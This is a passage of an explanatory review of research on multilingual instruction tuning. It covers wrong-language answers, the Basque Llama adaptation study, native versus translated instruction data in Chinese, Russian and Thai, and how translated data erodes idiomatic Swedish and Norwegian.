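The Llama base models almost always wrote in the right language, so they had learned to do this in pretraining, and Meta's tuning then suppressed the ability. Llama 3's assistant failed this test on every Korean prompt and passed only 31% of the time even in German. Cohere's Command R models, by contrast, improved with tuning. However, a base model could pass without giving a useful answer. Given a request in another language, the Command R base model often translated it instead of answering.

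English examples teach a model both to answer helpfully and to answer in English. In these failures, the models still answered helpfully, but in the wrong language. Chen, Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-3.5 to score models' answers, then changed the scores of wrong-language answers to zero. The English-tuned models' scores fell by far the most, which means that they had often given reasonable answers in the wrong language.

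The problem turned out to be easy to reduce. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned the Command R base model, its pass rate across all the languages in the test fell from 86.2% to 77.8% after English-only instruction tuning, and to 74.3% after English-only preference tuning. When other languages made up 10% of the instruction data, most of it machine-translated, the rate rose to 98.3%. They also got 99.0% without any training by putting five worked examples in the prompt, none of them in the language of the question. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since the model only needed a hint to use an ability it already had.

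Stray foreign words were harder to remove. Among responses that passed the line-by-line check, the share with no misplaced words fell from 98.7% for the base model to 93.4% after multilingual instruction and preference tuning. In a small sample of Chinese responses from Command R, the switches to English came where the next token was more uncertain, with an average of 3.6 likely tokens compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

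Shaham and colleagues, however, found that their PaLM 2 models replied in the language of the prompt whichever language they had been tuned on, which they attribute to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining. The small amount of tuning may also have mattered, because fewer than 5,000 examples are less likely than a company's full post-training to override what a model learned in pretraining.

Whole answers in the wrong language soon became rare in leading models. Llama 3.1, whose instruction examples were 3% multilingual according to Meta, passed 99.0% of the time across the 15 languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked for misplaced Latin characters in responses that should have used other scripts. It found them in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.67% from GPT-5, but 5.07% from a large Qwen3 model.

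### The Basque experiment

Sainz and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of how to build an assistant in a lower-resource language. Basque has about a thousandth as much text in Common Crawl as English, and had no large, good-quality instruction dataset. The team used three starting models, each with 8 billion parameters:

- the Llama 3.1 base model
- the same base model after continued pretraining on Basque text
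- Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's finished assistant

The team had three kinds of training data to add: 4.3 million Basque documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens; a million English instructions with responses, all generated by Llama 3.1 Instruct; and a Basque translation of those instructions, made by the Basque-adapted base model. Each could be included or left out, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations. The team dropped those that would have repeated a model's earlier training, which left 18 variants, including the original Instruct model.

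They tested the variants on 14 Basque benchmarks and in the arena, which ran for two weeks and drew 12,890 preferences from 1,680 participants. If a participant's verdicts on content and language conflicted, a third question settled the overall preference. The team offered prizes to attract volunteers, then banned some who voted carelessly to win them. Arena scores are Bradley–Terry coefficients multiplied by 400 and centred on 1000. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 56% of their comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead about 68%.

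These are the results for variants that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct:

| Data added | Average Basque benchmark score | Overall arena score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 722 |
| Basque instructions | 56.8 | 918 |
| English and Basque instructions | 57.5 | 936 |
| Basque text | 62.7 | 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 64.2 | 1038 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.7 | 1050 |
| Basque text, English and Basque instructions | 64.2 | 1050 |

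Basque text made the biggest difference. Combined with English instructions, it raised the original model's benchmark average by 12 points and its arena score by more than 300. Without any instructions, the model scored about 100 points lower in the arena. Sainz and colleagues' explanation is that the model forgot some of its ability to act as an assistant as it trained on ordinary Basque documents, and that instruction examples in either language helped to preserve it. Benchmark scores barely differed, so a team that relied on them alone would have missed the loss.

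The language of the instructions hardly mattered. Basque instructions had a 12-point advantage (1050 to 1038), but the 90% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. On language quality alone, the three best variants scored 1036, 1034 and 1038. Once the model had been trained on enough Basque text, a million translated Basque instructions had no visible effect on how good its Basque seemed to participants.

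When the team started from the Llama base model instead, English instructions scored higher than Basque ones, 1017 to 985. Errors in the translations may partly explain this, but the team did not test it. Using both languages gave the most consistent results across starting models.

The usual approach, which PLLuM followed for Polish, is to continue pretraining a base model and then tune it. In Basque, variants built on Meta's instruction-tuned model did better. When trained on all three kinds of data, they scored 1050, compared with 1025 for those built on the base model and 1022 for those built on the Basque-adapted model. This suggests that much of Meta's post-training carried over to a language it had not targeted. That post-training covered seven languages besides English, so the benefit may not have come from English alone.

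### Scaling up, and the cost to English and Spanish

The team then applied one recipe, Basque text with English instructions, to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The resulting model had no Basque instructions at all in its added data. It came close to two leading commercial models of the time:

| Model | Overall | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
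| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
| Adapted Llama 3.1 70B | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |

All three were effectively tied on language. On questions about Basque culture and the Basque Country, the adapted model scored 77.7%, compared with 53.5% before adaptation and 74.8% for GPT-4o. This is probably the strongest single result in favour of doing without instructions in the target language. The model learned the language and the local knowledge from ordinary Basque text, while English examples kept it behaving as an assistant.

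The smaller models paid for their Basque with some of their English and Spanish, which matters in a community where most people use more than one language. Four of the benchmarks exist in all three languages. Averaging them for the variants that started from the 8B Instruct model gives:

| Data added | Basque | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Basque text | 62.0 | 76.7 | 69.2 |
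| Basque text, English instructions | 65.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.0 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Basque text, English and Basque instructions | 64.9 | 78.9 | 73.0 |

The loss was largest in mathematics, where the model's score on English school problems fell from 87.2 to 68.4 after training on Basque text alone, but only to 81.2 when the training also included English instructions. On average, the 70B model lost less than 2 points across the four English tests and nothing in Spanish, so larger models may be able to learn an extra language while losing less of their existing ability.

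### Safety in Basque

Sainz and colleagues did no safety training of their own. They wanted to know whether the safety of Meta's assistant would survive the adaptation, and wrote 50 prompts in Basque, with English translations, on subjects such as self-harm, drugs and terrorism. Some were clearly unsafe and others only looked unsafe. Three members of the team reviewed the answers. The violation rate is the share of unsafe prompts that drew an unsafe response:

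| Model | Violations in Basque | Violations in English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct, original | 8% | 4% |
| 8B Instruct, adapted to Basque | 24% | 16% |
| 8B base, adapted to Basque | 44% | 20% |
| 70B Instruct, original | 20% | 8% |
| 70B Instruct, adapted to Basque | 4% | 4% |

All three adapted models were trained on the same added data, Basque text with English instructions. The one built on the base model was the least safe in Basque, which suggests that some of the Instruct model's safety training carried over. Its accuracy on a Basque test of social bias was also lower, at 51.7% against 70.8% for the version built on Instruct. The models almost never refused a harmless prompt, so their safety did not come from refusing everything sensitive.

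The original 8B model's low violation rate in Basque reflects its poor grasp of the language, but that cannot explain why violations also rose in English, from 4% to 16%. The adaptation may have weakened the model's safety training, but the sample is too small to be sure. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which implies only 25 unsafe prompts. In that case, the 8B model's unsafe answers in English would have risen from one to four, and the 70B model's apparent improvement in Basque would be a drop from five to one.

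### What the Basque study left untested

None of the 18 variants was trained on instructions written by a Basque speaker. The experiment compared English synthetic data with a machine translation of it. This is good evidence that translated instructions add little once a model has been trained on enough Basque text, but it does not show whether native instructions would add more. The team used the arena preferences only to evaluate the models, and released them for others to use in preference tuning. It listed human-written instructions as future work.

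## Do native instructions beat translated ones?

Native instructions beat translated ones on some tests and make little difference on others. The two main experiments, one in Spanish, Russian and Chinese and the other in Thai, found the clearest gains in reading comprehension and on questions resembling the native training data. Native authorship may not have caused these gains, because the native sets also differed from the translated ones in subject, length and style of answer.

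### Equal amounts of Spanish, Russian and Chinese

The Basque experiment compared translated instructions with English ones, while Chen and colleagues compared them with native ones, a comparison they believed nobody had made systematically before. Their native data consisted of 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese pairs from Aya's volunteers. They drew the same numbers of pairs from Aya's English portion and translated them with Google Translate and Cohere's Command R.

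They then tuned eight base models on each set: Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Gemma, and five sizes of Qwen 1.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA and tuned each model on one language at a time.

This table gives the eight models' average score on each of five tests. For XQuAD, MGSM and MMLU, the average also covers the three languages.

| Test | Original language of the test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
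|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (multiple-choice exams) | Chinese | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| TyDi QA (questions about an article) | Russian | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | English | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | English | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | English | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

Native data had its largest advantage on XQuAD. The strongest model, Qwen1.5-14B, gave exactly the right answer 36.5% of the time after native tuning, compared with 28.5% and 26.4% after tuning on the two translations. Native tuning also led on a more lenient version of the test, which accepts any response that contains the right answer, by 58.1% to 42.4% and 46.1%. This suggests that the advantage did not come only from learning to be brief, which helps on the strict version because a model fails if it puts the right answer in a longer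 sentence.

Native data had no such advantage in mathematics. It gave the best MGSM score for four of the eight models, and a translation did for the other four. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), which tested synthetic data, reports that Qwen3-8B gained more from translated worked solutions than from solutions a model had generated directly in the target language. A proof or calculation has much the same steps in any language, so a native writer has less to add.

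The quality of the test's translation does not explain why MMLU showed so little difference between native and translated instructions. Chen and colleagues used a ChatGPT translation of MMLU, then repeated the test in Spanish and Chinese with a professional human translation, and the scores hardly changed.

Many of these gaps are small enough for chance to matter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of LoRA's added parameters and the order of the examples. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their model was much larger and had a different design, so the 7.7-point range does not apply directly to these gaps, but it is a reason not to rely on any single run.

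In Chen and colleagues' results, native data beat both translations for all eight models on both CMMLU and XQuAD. This consistency is more convincing than the individual scores because an unlucky run is unlikely to explain it. However, all eight models were trained on the same few datasets, so the results show that Aya's Chinese examples worked better than this particular sample of translated English ones, but not that another native set would do the same.

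Chen and colleagues also argue that the advantage grows as models improve, which would make native data more important for today's systems. For each test, they calculated the gap

ΔS = S_native − ½(S_Command R + S_Google)

and correlated it with S_native, the native-tuned model's score. The correlation was strong for XQuAD and open-ended questions. But S_native is part of ΔS, so a lucky native run raises both numbers and creates some correlation by itself. Within the Qwen family, the XQuAD gap was between 7 and 11.5 points at every size and did not grow steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

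### Open-ended questions and the choice of judge

Most people do not use an assistant to take multiple-choice exams. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the models on open-ended questions from OpenAssistant. They used 50 English questions that people had translated into each language, and another 50 that users had originally asked in that language. Two judge models, GPT-4-Turbo and Cohere's Command R+, rated each answer from 1 to 5, for a total between 50 and 250. These are the averages for the eight tuned models:

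| Questions | Judge model | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | GPT-4-Turbo | 166 | 122 | 120 |
| Translated from English | Command R+ | 155 | 154 | 156 |
| Asked in the language | GPT-4-Turbo | 160 | 165 | 156 |
| Asked in the language | Command R+ | 159 | 160 | 160 |

Native data had a large advantage in one of the four combinations and almost none in the others. For Qwen1.5-14B, the result reversed. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, native tuning scored higher than tuning on the Command R translation on translated questions (204 against 153), but lower on native questions (182 against 206).

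GPT-4-Turbo marked models tuned on translations down by about 40 points when the questions were translated, while Command R+ marked the same answers only slightly lower. The large drop is strange because these models should do best on translated questions, and native tuning should help most with questions that native speakers actually ask. Chen and colleagues could not settle the matter, partly because neither company discloses its judge's training data. They suggest that the judges may themselves have been instruction-tuned on translated data.

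No native speakers rated these answers. Until they do, the 166 to 122 result is weak evidence that people would prefer the native-tuned models.

### The round-trip test

Translated data could do worse than native data because of the translation itself or because the English originals lack local knowledge. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two causes.

The team translated the native Chinese examples into English and then back into Chinese. These "round-trip" examples kept the subjects that Chinese contributors had chosen, but had been translated twice. The team compared them with examples that were originally in English and had been translated once. The round-trip data should do worse if translation errors were the main problem, and better if the content mattered more.

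On the Chinese exam questions in CMMLU, the round-trip data did better in all ten of the comparisons that Chen and colleagues highlight, which cover five models and two translators. Averaging these gives:

| Training data | CMMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Native Chinese | 59.4% |
| Chinese, translated into English and back | 58.3% |
| English, translated into Chinese | 56.3% |

The total gap between native and translated data is 3.1 points. Translating the native data into another language and back accounts for 1.1 points, and starting from English examples accounts for the other 2.0. Translating twice probably did more damage than translating once would, so translation errors may account for less than 1.1 points.

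The Russian results were less consistent. On TyDi QA, round-trip data did better for four of the five models with Google Translate but only two of the five with Command R. The Russian training set had just 423 examples, so these results are probably noisier.

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing language-specific knowledge could do more harm than translation defects. The experiment supports the idea that content matters, but the Chinese and English contributors to Aya were different people who chose their own topics and wrote answers in their own way. Round-trip translation preserves the mix of tasks, the typical length of an answer and the amount of explanation, as well as any knowledge of China, so any of these could have produced the 2-point difference.

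Local knowledge is also a poor explanation for the biggest gap in the study, which was on XQuAD. Its passages and questions were translated from English, and the answer is always in the passage, so a model can copy it without any special knowledge of Spain or Russia. Chen and colleagues did not report a round-trip result for XQuAD, where it would have been especially useful.

### Lower learning rates and more languages

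Native data is expensive, so Chen and colleagues looked for ways to avoid needing it. They first cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, to a hundredth of its original value. In a separate test, they kept the original rate but trained on eight languages together, adding Arabic, Finnish, German, Hindi and Irish. Each language had 241 examples, for a total of 1,928.

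The averages for all eight models show that these two changes had different effects:

| Training method | Test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | CMMLU | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Lower learning rate | CMMLU | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Eight languages | CMMLU | 54.0 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Original | XQuAD | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Lower learning rate | XQuAD | 19.9 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
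| Eight languages | XQuAD | 28.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the difference on CMMLU. On XQuAD, mixing languages raised every score but left native data about 8 points ahead. The XQuAD gap almost disappeared at the lower learning rate in Chen and colleagues' results, although they describe it as always large. It shrank mainly because the native-tuned models got worse. Native-tuned Llama 2, for example, fell from 30.3% to 18.5%.

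The lower learning rate probably left the models close to where they started. The Russian set was so small that ten passes through it gave a model only about 70 updates, each a hundredth of the size it had been at the higher rate. Different datasets will produce similar models if none of them changes the model much. A developer who needs to teach a base model to act as an assistant may have to change the model more than this.

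These results also suggest that the CMMLU gap may exist because native data did less damage than translated data to what the models had learned in pretraining. If a lightly trained model scores about 53.4, native Chinese examples added almost nothing to its knowledge of Chinese exam subjects, while translated examples lowered its score to 50.9. This explanation would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, but Chen and colleagues do not give scores for the untuned models, which would be needed to confirm it.

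Mixing languages affected Qwen1.5-14B and Llama 2 differently on the open-ended questions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to translated questions, the Qwen1.5-14B model tuned on native data still led, scoring 210 against 146 and 141. The Llama 2 model tuned on native data lost its lead because its score dropped from 172 to 122.

### A professional dataset in Thai

Aya's volunteers chose their own topics, whereas *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) is a native dataset built for professional use in Thailand, covering law, medicine, finance and retail. It has 28,098 training examples and 6,916 test examples, all human-written. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to summaries and creative writing.

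The team began with 27,351 documents from 86 Thai websites, most of them run by government agencies and listed companies. Annotators had to be native speakers and pass an exam on all seven task types. Each received a document and a task, wrote an instruction and an answer, and, for factual tasks, explained why the answer was correct.

Quality control then had three stages:

- Annotators rechecked and corrected a 10% sample of the examples.
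- Specialists in law, medicine and finance reviewed every example in their field. They returned faulty ones with reasons and references until they could accept them all, and marked the examples that required knowledge specific to Thailand.
- AI researchers set formatting rules for each type of task, and a separate group of annotators applied them.

To keep test material out of training, the team put all examples based on the same document in the same split.

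Limkonchotiwat and colleagues compared this data with Thai machine translations of Alpaca and Dolly, keeping the total number of examples equal. In one comparison, they trained a model on either 10,000 translated Alpaca examples or 5,000 of those plus 5,000 native ones. GPT-4.1 judged whether answers to the Thai test were correct. The other two tests in the table, from a public ranking of Thai models, are MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of 10, and a set of language-understanding tasks.

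| Base model | Training data | Accuracy on the team's own test | Thai MT-Bench | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translated | 28.4% | 3.05 | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half native | 39.8% | 3.00 | 47.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Translated | 46.6% | 3.98 | 51.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Half native | 54.2% | 4.25 | 53.7% |
| SEA-LION v2 8B | Translated | 48.9% | 4.54 | 43.3% |
| SEA-LION v2 8B | Half native | 52.8% | 4.52 | 43.8% |

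SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, gained the least on the team's own test, possibly because it already handled Thai instructions better than the other two.

The pattern held at other sizes, from 5,000 to 30,000 examples. Half-native data won all 54 comparisons on the team's own test, counting accuracy, fluency and quality of reasoning separately. On the other tests it won 44 of 72 comparisons: 23 of 24 with Gemma, but only 21 of 48 with Llama and SEA-LION.

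Some of those losses may be weak evidence of lower quality. Half of the outside comparisons for each model came from translation and text-generation tasks scored by word overlap with a reference, which can give a good answer a low score for using different words. On MT-Bench, which is closer to what an assistant does, half-native data won 12 of 18 comparisons.

### Why the Thai advantage is hard to interpret

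The half-native models had an advantage on this test because their training examples came from the same websites, annotators and professional fields as the test examples. Law made up 64% of the training data and 68% of the test. Alpaca and Dolly contain general requests from an English-speaking setting, so even an excellent Thai translation of them would help less with questions about Thai construction permits.

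The style of the answers also favoured the native data. Experts required an answer followed by an explanation, and Limkonchotiwat and colleagues note that the dataset's answers are long. GPT-4.1 graded responses using those answers as references. On factual questions, it gave full marks for reasoning that was complete and as clear as the reference. A model trained on thousands of such answers had already learned to write in that style.

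This problem is easier to see with larger amounts of translated data. Gemma's accuracy on the Thai test was 46.6% after 10,000 translated Alpaca examples, 38.1% after 20,000, 32.7% after 30,000 and 14.4% after all 52,000. Over the same range, its score on the language-understanding tasks rose from 51.7% to 53.2%, so it had not lost its ability to understand Thai. Further training on Alpaca probably moved it towards a kind of answer that did badly on this test.

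The judge, GPT-4.1, also agreed only weakly with people. When it and Thai annotators ranked the same answers, their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. GPT-4.1 picked the annotators' favourite 48.7% of the time. Random disagreements would tend to average out over almost 7,000 test questions, but a consistent preference for answers that resemble the reference would not.

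Native data may still have taught the models something about Thailand. Before tuning on the dataset, existing assistants did much worse on open-ended questions that needed Thai knowledge than on general ones. Gemini 2.0 scored 62% on the Thai questions and 79% on the general ones, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% and 31%. But the results for the tuned models combine both kinds of question, so they do not show whether native data narrowed this gap. Translating the Thai examples into English and back, or translating English legal and medical questions into Thai, would have helped separate the effect of native authorship from that of subject matter.

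Both experiments also replaced instructions and responses together, so they don't show which matters more to a developer who can afford native speakers for only one. *The Art of Asking* (2025) hints that instructions matter in synthetic data. Small edits that made translated prompts more natural or better suited to the culture led to substantially different responses. A separate comparison would be needed to show whether native-written prompts have the same effect.

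### How translated tests can favour translated training

The Thai test favored native data, but a translated test can put it at a disadvantage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found this when they tested their Greek models on school mathematics. People translated 250 of the problems, and a commercial language model translated another 1,095. The same family of models had also generated the Greek solutions in their training data.

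| Model | Human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Tuned on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Tuned on a subset of them | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Tuned on reasoning, then general examples as well | 87.6% | 90.4% |

The original model scored highest of the four on the human-translated problems, but two of the three tuned models beat it by more than 4 points on the machine-translated ones. The two sets contained different problems, but if the machine-translated set had simply been harder, the tuned models should have scored lower on it too, and all three scored slightly higher. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that tuning had adapted the models to one company's style of Greek.

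An ordinary check for leaked test questions would have missed this, because the problems were new to the models and only the style was familiar. The training solutions were generated in Greek, not translated, so a shared source of text can distort a test even when the training answers aren't translated.

Chen and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem, since neither Google Translate nor Command R produced their translated tests. Any general bias in those tests toward translated language should still have helped the models trained on translations. The models trained on native data still scored higher on XQuAD, which makes that result more persuasive. The equal scores on mathematics and MMLU are harder to interpret, because such a bias could have hidden a small advantage for native data.

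Judge models may have a similar bias. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) aims to correct it, and tests judges on translated comparisons in 23 languages and on a collection in 18 languages that prioritises native-speaker data. Testing on both is sensible because a judge that does well only on translated comparisons may not detect whether native data has helped.

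A translated test may also omit knowledge that native speakers would include. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 assistants on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models. A value of 1 means both tests rank the models identically, and 0.5 means they agree on roughly three pairs in four.

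| Native test | Agreement with translated MMLU | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

Strong models tend to do well on everything, which explains some of the agreement between translated and native scores. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's translated score still helped predict its native score after controlling for the model's size and reading ability in the language. It did for the Swedish exams, explaining a further 12.8% of the variation between models. The improvement was not statistically significant for the test of facts about Sweden. That was the only test that required written answers instead of multiple choice, which may explain part of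 the difference.

High agreement here doesn't show that translated MMLU is a good test of the effect of native data. The 29 assistants ranged from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and almost any reasonable test will separate a very small model from a very large one. Chen and colleagues were looking for differences of a few points between versions of the same model, which a translated test could miss even if it ranked the 29 assistants well.

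### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison on the leading models of 2026. The strongest model they tested, Qwen1.5-14B, dates from February 2024. The closest recent work has no native data but shows how much harm poor translations can cause.

Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, tuned four small assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters in 50 European languages. One version of the training data was a direct machine translation of Alpaca. For another, they used a larger model, Gemma 4, to choose how to handle each example. It classified 54% as suitable for direct translation and another 25% as translatable if some part, such as program code or a fixed label, was left unchanged. It rebuilt the remaining 21% in the target language because translation would have broken the task. For instance, a request for a rhyming word needs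 a new pair of words. Gemma 4 then checked and corrected every example.

They tested the results on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The average accuracy was:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None added | 30.9% |
| Direct translation | 21.7% |
| Tasks preserved or rebuilt | 31.2% |
| Tasks preserved or rebuilt, then checked | 34.9% |

Direct translation therefore made the models worse at following instructions than before. The final version beat direct translation in all 200 combinations of model and language. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between individual languages mean little, but chance is very unlikely to explain a win in all 200.

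On a separate test, direct translation raised word overlap with a set of reference answers from 0.124 to 0.203. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the training had worked.

These findings complicate the conclusion from the round-trip test, where passing the Chinese data through a translator twice lowered exam scores by about 1 point. Here, a single translation lowered scores on instructions with precise requirements by 9 points. An exam mostly measures knowledge, which a few broken examples barely change. But a model repeatedly trained on requests for ten words paired with twelve-word responses may learn to ignore the number.

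The quality of the translation matters too. Sant and colleagues used NLLB, a dedicated translation model that handles each part of an example separately. They also tried the older Okapi data, which ChatGPT had translated. In the 17 languages covered by both datasets and the test, models tuned on Okapi's Alpaca examples scored 37.7%, only 2 points below models tuned on the new data. Part of the improvement over NLLB may also come from Gemma 4's writing, since it rewrote many responses as well as repairing the tasks.

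A native writer avoids these errors without special procedures. Someone writing a grammar exercise in Finnish will include a mistake in Finnish, and someone asking for a rhyme will hear whether the answer rhymes. But careful processing can also preserve most such tasks in translation, so broken translations are more a reason to distrust carelessly translated data than to insist on native data.

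## Does translated training data make a model's language unnatural?

Translated training data made models' language less natural in Swedish and Norwegian, the two languages where researchers have tested this most directly. Swedish models tuned on translated instructions lost much of their preference for idiomatic phrasing but kept most of their grammar. Native Norwegian speakers found a model tuned on translated responses less fluent than one trained on Norwegian responses it had generated itself. Neither experiment included a model tuned on responses written by native speakers, so they show the harm of translated data more clearly than the benefit of native data.

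### How a fluent model learns translationese

A base model pretrained on enough Norwegian text gives natural Norwegian phrases a high probability. Instruction tuning then makes the words in the example responses more probable and other words less probable, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.

The arithmetic shows which words lose most. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training adjusted these scores directly, one step with learning rate η would change them as follows, where p is the token's probability before the step:

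- the token in the example response: +η(1 − p)
- every other token: −ηp

Suppose a translated response contains "på en natt i mai", a word-for-word copy of "on one night in May". Norwegian needs no preposition here, so the idiomatic phrase is "en natt i mai". If the base model gives "en" a probability of 0.6 at this point and "på" 0.05, the step raises the score of "på" by 0.95η and lowers the score of "en" by 0.6η. The score of "en" falls more than that of any other word because the fluent model had given it the highest probability.

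Training adjusts parameters that affect everything the model writes, so many translated responses can also make English patterns more likely in new sentences. Samuel and colleagues found "på en natt i mai" (literally "on a night in May") in the output of a model they had tuned on Norwegian translations. Translated prompts don't have this direct effect because the loss excludes them.

### Swedish models before and after tuning

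In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) measured the effect with pairs of Swedish sentences. One set, from a popular book about English influence on Swedish translations, contrasts translationese with natural wording. It pairs "Låt oss ta en titt", a literal version of "let us take a look", with "Kom så kollar vi", literally "come then we check". Another set pairs idioms with versions that have one word changed. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, and the wrong version replaces pears with oranges, as in English.

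The test uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is to a model, averaged over its N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)])

A model passes if the better sentence has the lower perplexity, so guessing would score 50%. The natural sentences in the book tend to be shorter, which could bias the comparison. For the main translationese test, Kunz therefore kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens and the natural one was clearly better. This left 134 pairs for the largest model and 98 for the smaller ones.

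The organisation AI Sweden had adapted the largest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to Scandinavian languages and then tuned it on instructions translated by GPT-3.5. Kunz also adapted a 135-million-parameter English model with about 25 billion tokens of Swedish text. Its instruction data was about 457,000 synthetic English conversations that Google's Gemma had translated into Swedish.

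| Test | 135M model, before | 135M model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish or translationese | 69.4% | 50.0% | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Idioms | 81.8% | 68.4% | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Word-choice errors by learners | 85.6% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Other errors by learners | 92.7% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Swapped or missing words | 95.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

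The 8B model's score on translationese fell by 22 points, equivalent to 30 of the test's 134 pairs, while its grammar scores barely changed. The smaller model's translationese score fell to chance level. A developer who checked only for grammatical errors would have missed nearly all of the decline.

Kunz had told Gemma to make the translations as natural and idiomatic as possible, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. The loss came early in tuning, so using less data may not be enough to prevent it. Kunz suggests trying a lower learning rate or mixing ordinary Swedish text into the tuning data.

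The 8B model had taken much longer to learn the preference than to learn grammar. It had reached 95% of its final accuracy on most grammar tests before AI Sweden trained it on any Scandinavian text, but reaching that level on translationese took 5,325 of the 18,833 training steps. A small model trained only on Swedish did worse on both idioms and translationese than the one adapted from English, so English pretraining was not the obstacle.

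Translation may not explain the whole drop. The instruction data was formal and often technical, while many of the natural alternatives are more common in speech. A model tuned on formal answers by Swedish writers might also give "Kom så kollar vi" a lower probability, but Kunz had no such model for comparison. The test also measured the probability of isolated sentences, not what the models wrote in answer to questions.

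### Rewarding a model's own Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues looked for a way to build an assistant without exposing it to unnatural responses. They wanted to avoid using any Norwegian instruction dataset, and their method had three stages.

The first stage was continued pretraining on Norwegian text, where the model learns to write Norwegian. The researchers used NorMistral 11B, which an earlier project had adapted from Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model from the French company Mistral.

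In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model for one pass over the 1,000 English examples from LIMA, which took only 31 steps. The model learned to respond to requests, though it sometimes responded in English.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on the model's own Norwegian answers. A model translated the prompts into Norwegian from No Robots, a set of about 10,000 English conversations written by people. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight responses. A judge model compared each one with the original English response and gave it a score from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, safety and suitable length. The judge's instructions mentioned tone and readability but did not include a fluency score. An English answer to a Norwegian question could receive at most 2 points.

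Training aimed to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the judge's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far their probabilities for the next token have moved apart:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(w) × log(π(w) / π₀(w)), summed over every possible token w

The divergence is zero when training changes nothing. If only two tokens were possible and training moved their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, it would be about 0.19. The penalty makes the model less likely to drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses in the judge's scoring. Samuel and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the model could still change if this improved its scores.

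Raw scores are awkward to train on because some prompts are easier than others. An answer that scores 7 may be poor for a simple question and excellent for a hard one. The team therefore compared each response with the others in its group of eight:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the eight responses score 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best response gets A = (9 − 6) / 2 = 1.5, the worst gets −1.5, and the two that scored 6 get zero. Training then makes the tokens of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable, in proportion to A.

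The judge therefore does not need to write good Norwegian. Learning from comparisons is limited because a judge can choose only among the answers it gets, but this helps when those answers are already well written. If all eight responses are fluent, the one it picks is fluent too, and no foreign phrase enters the training data.

### What the Norwegian speakers preferred

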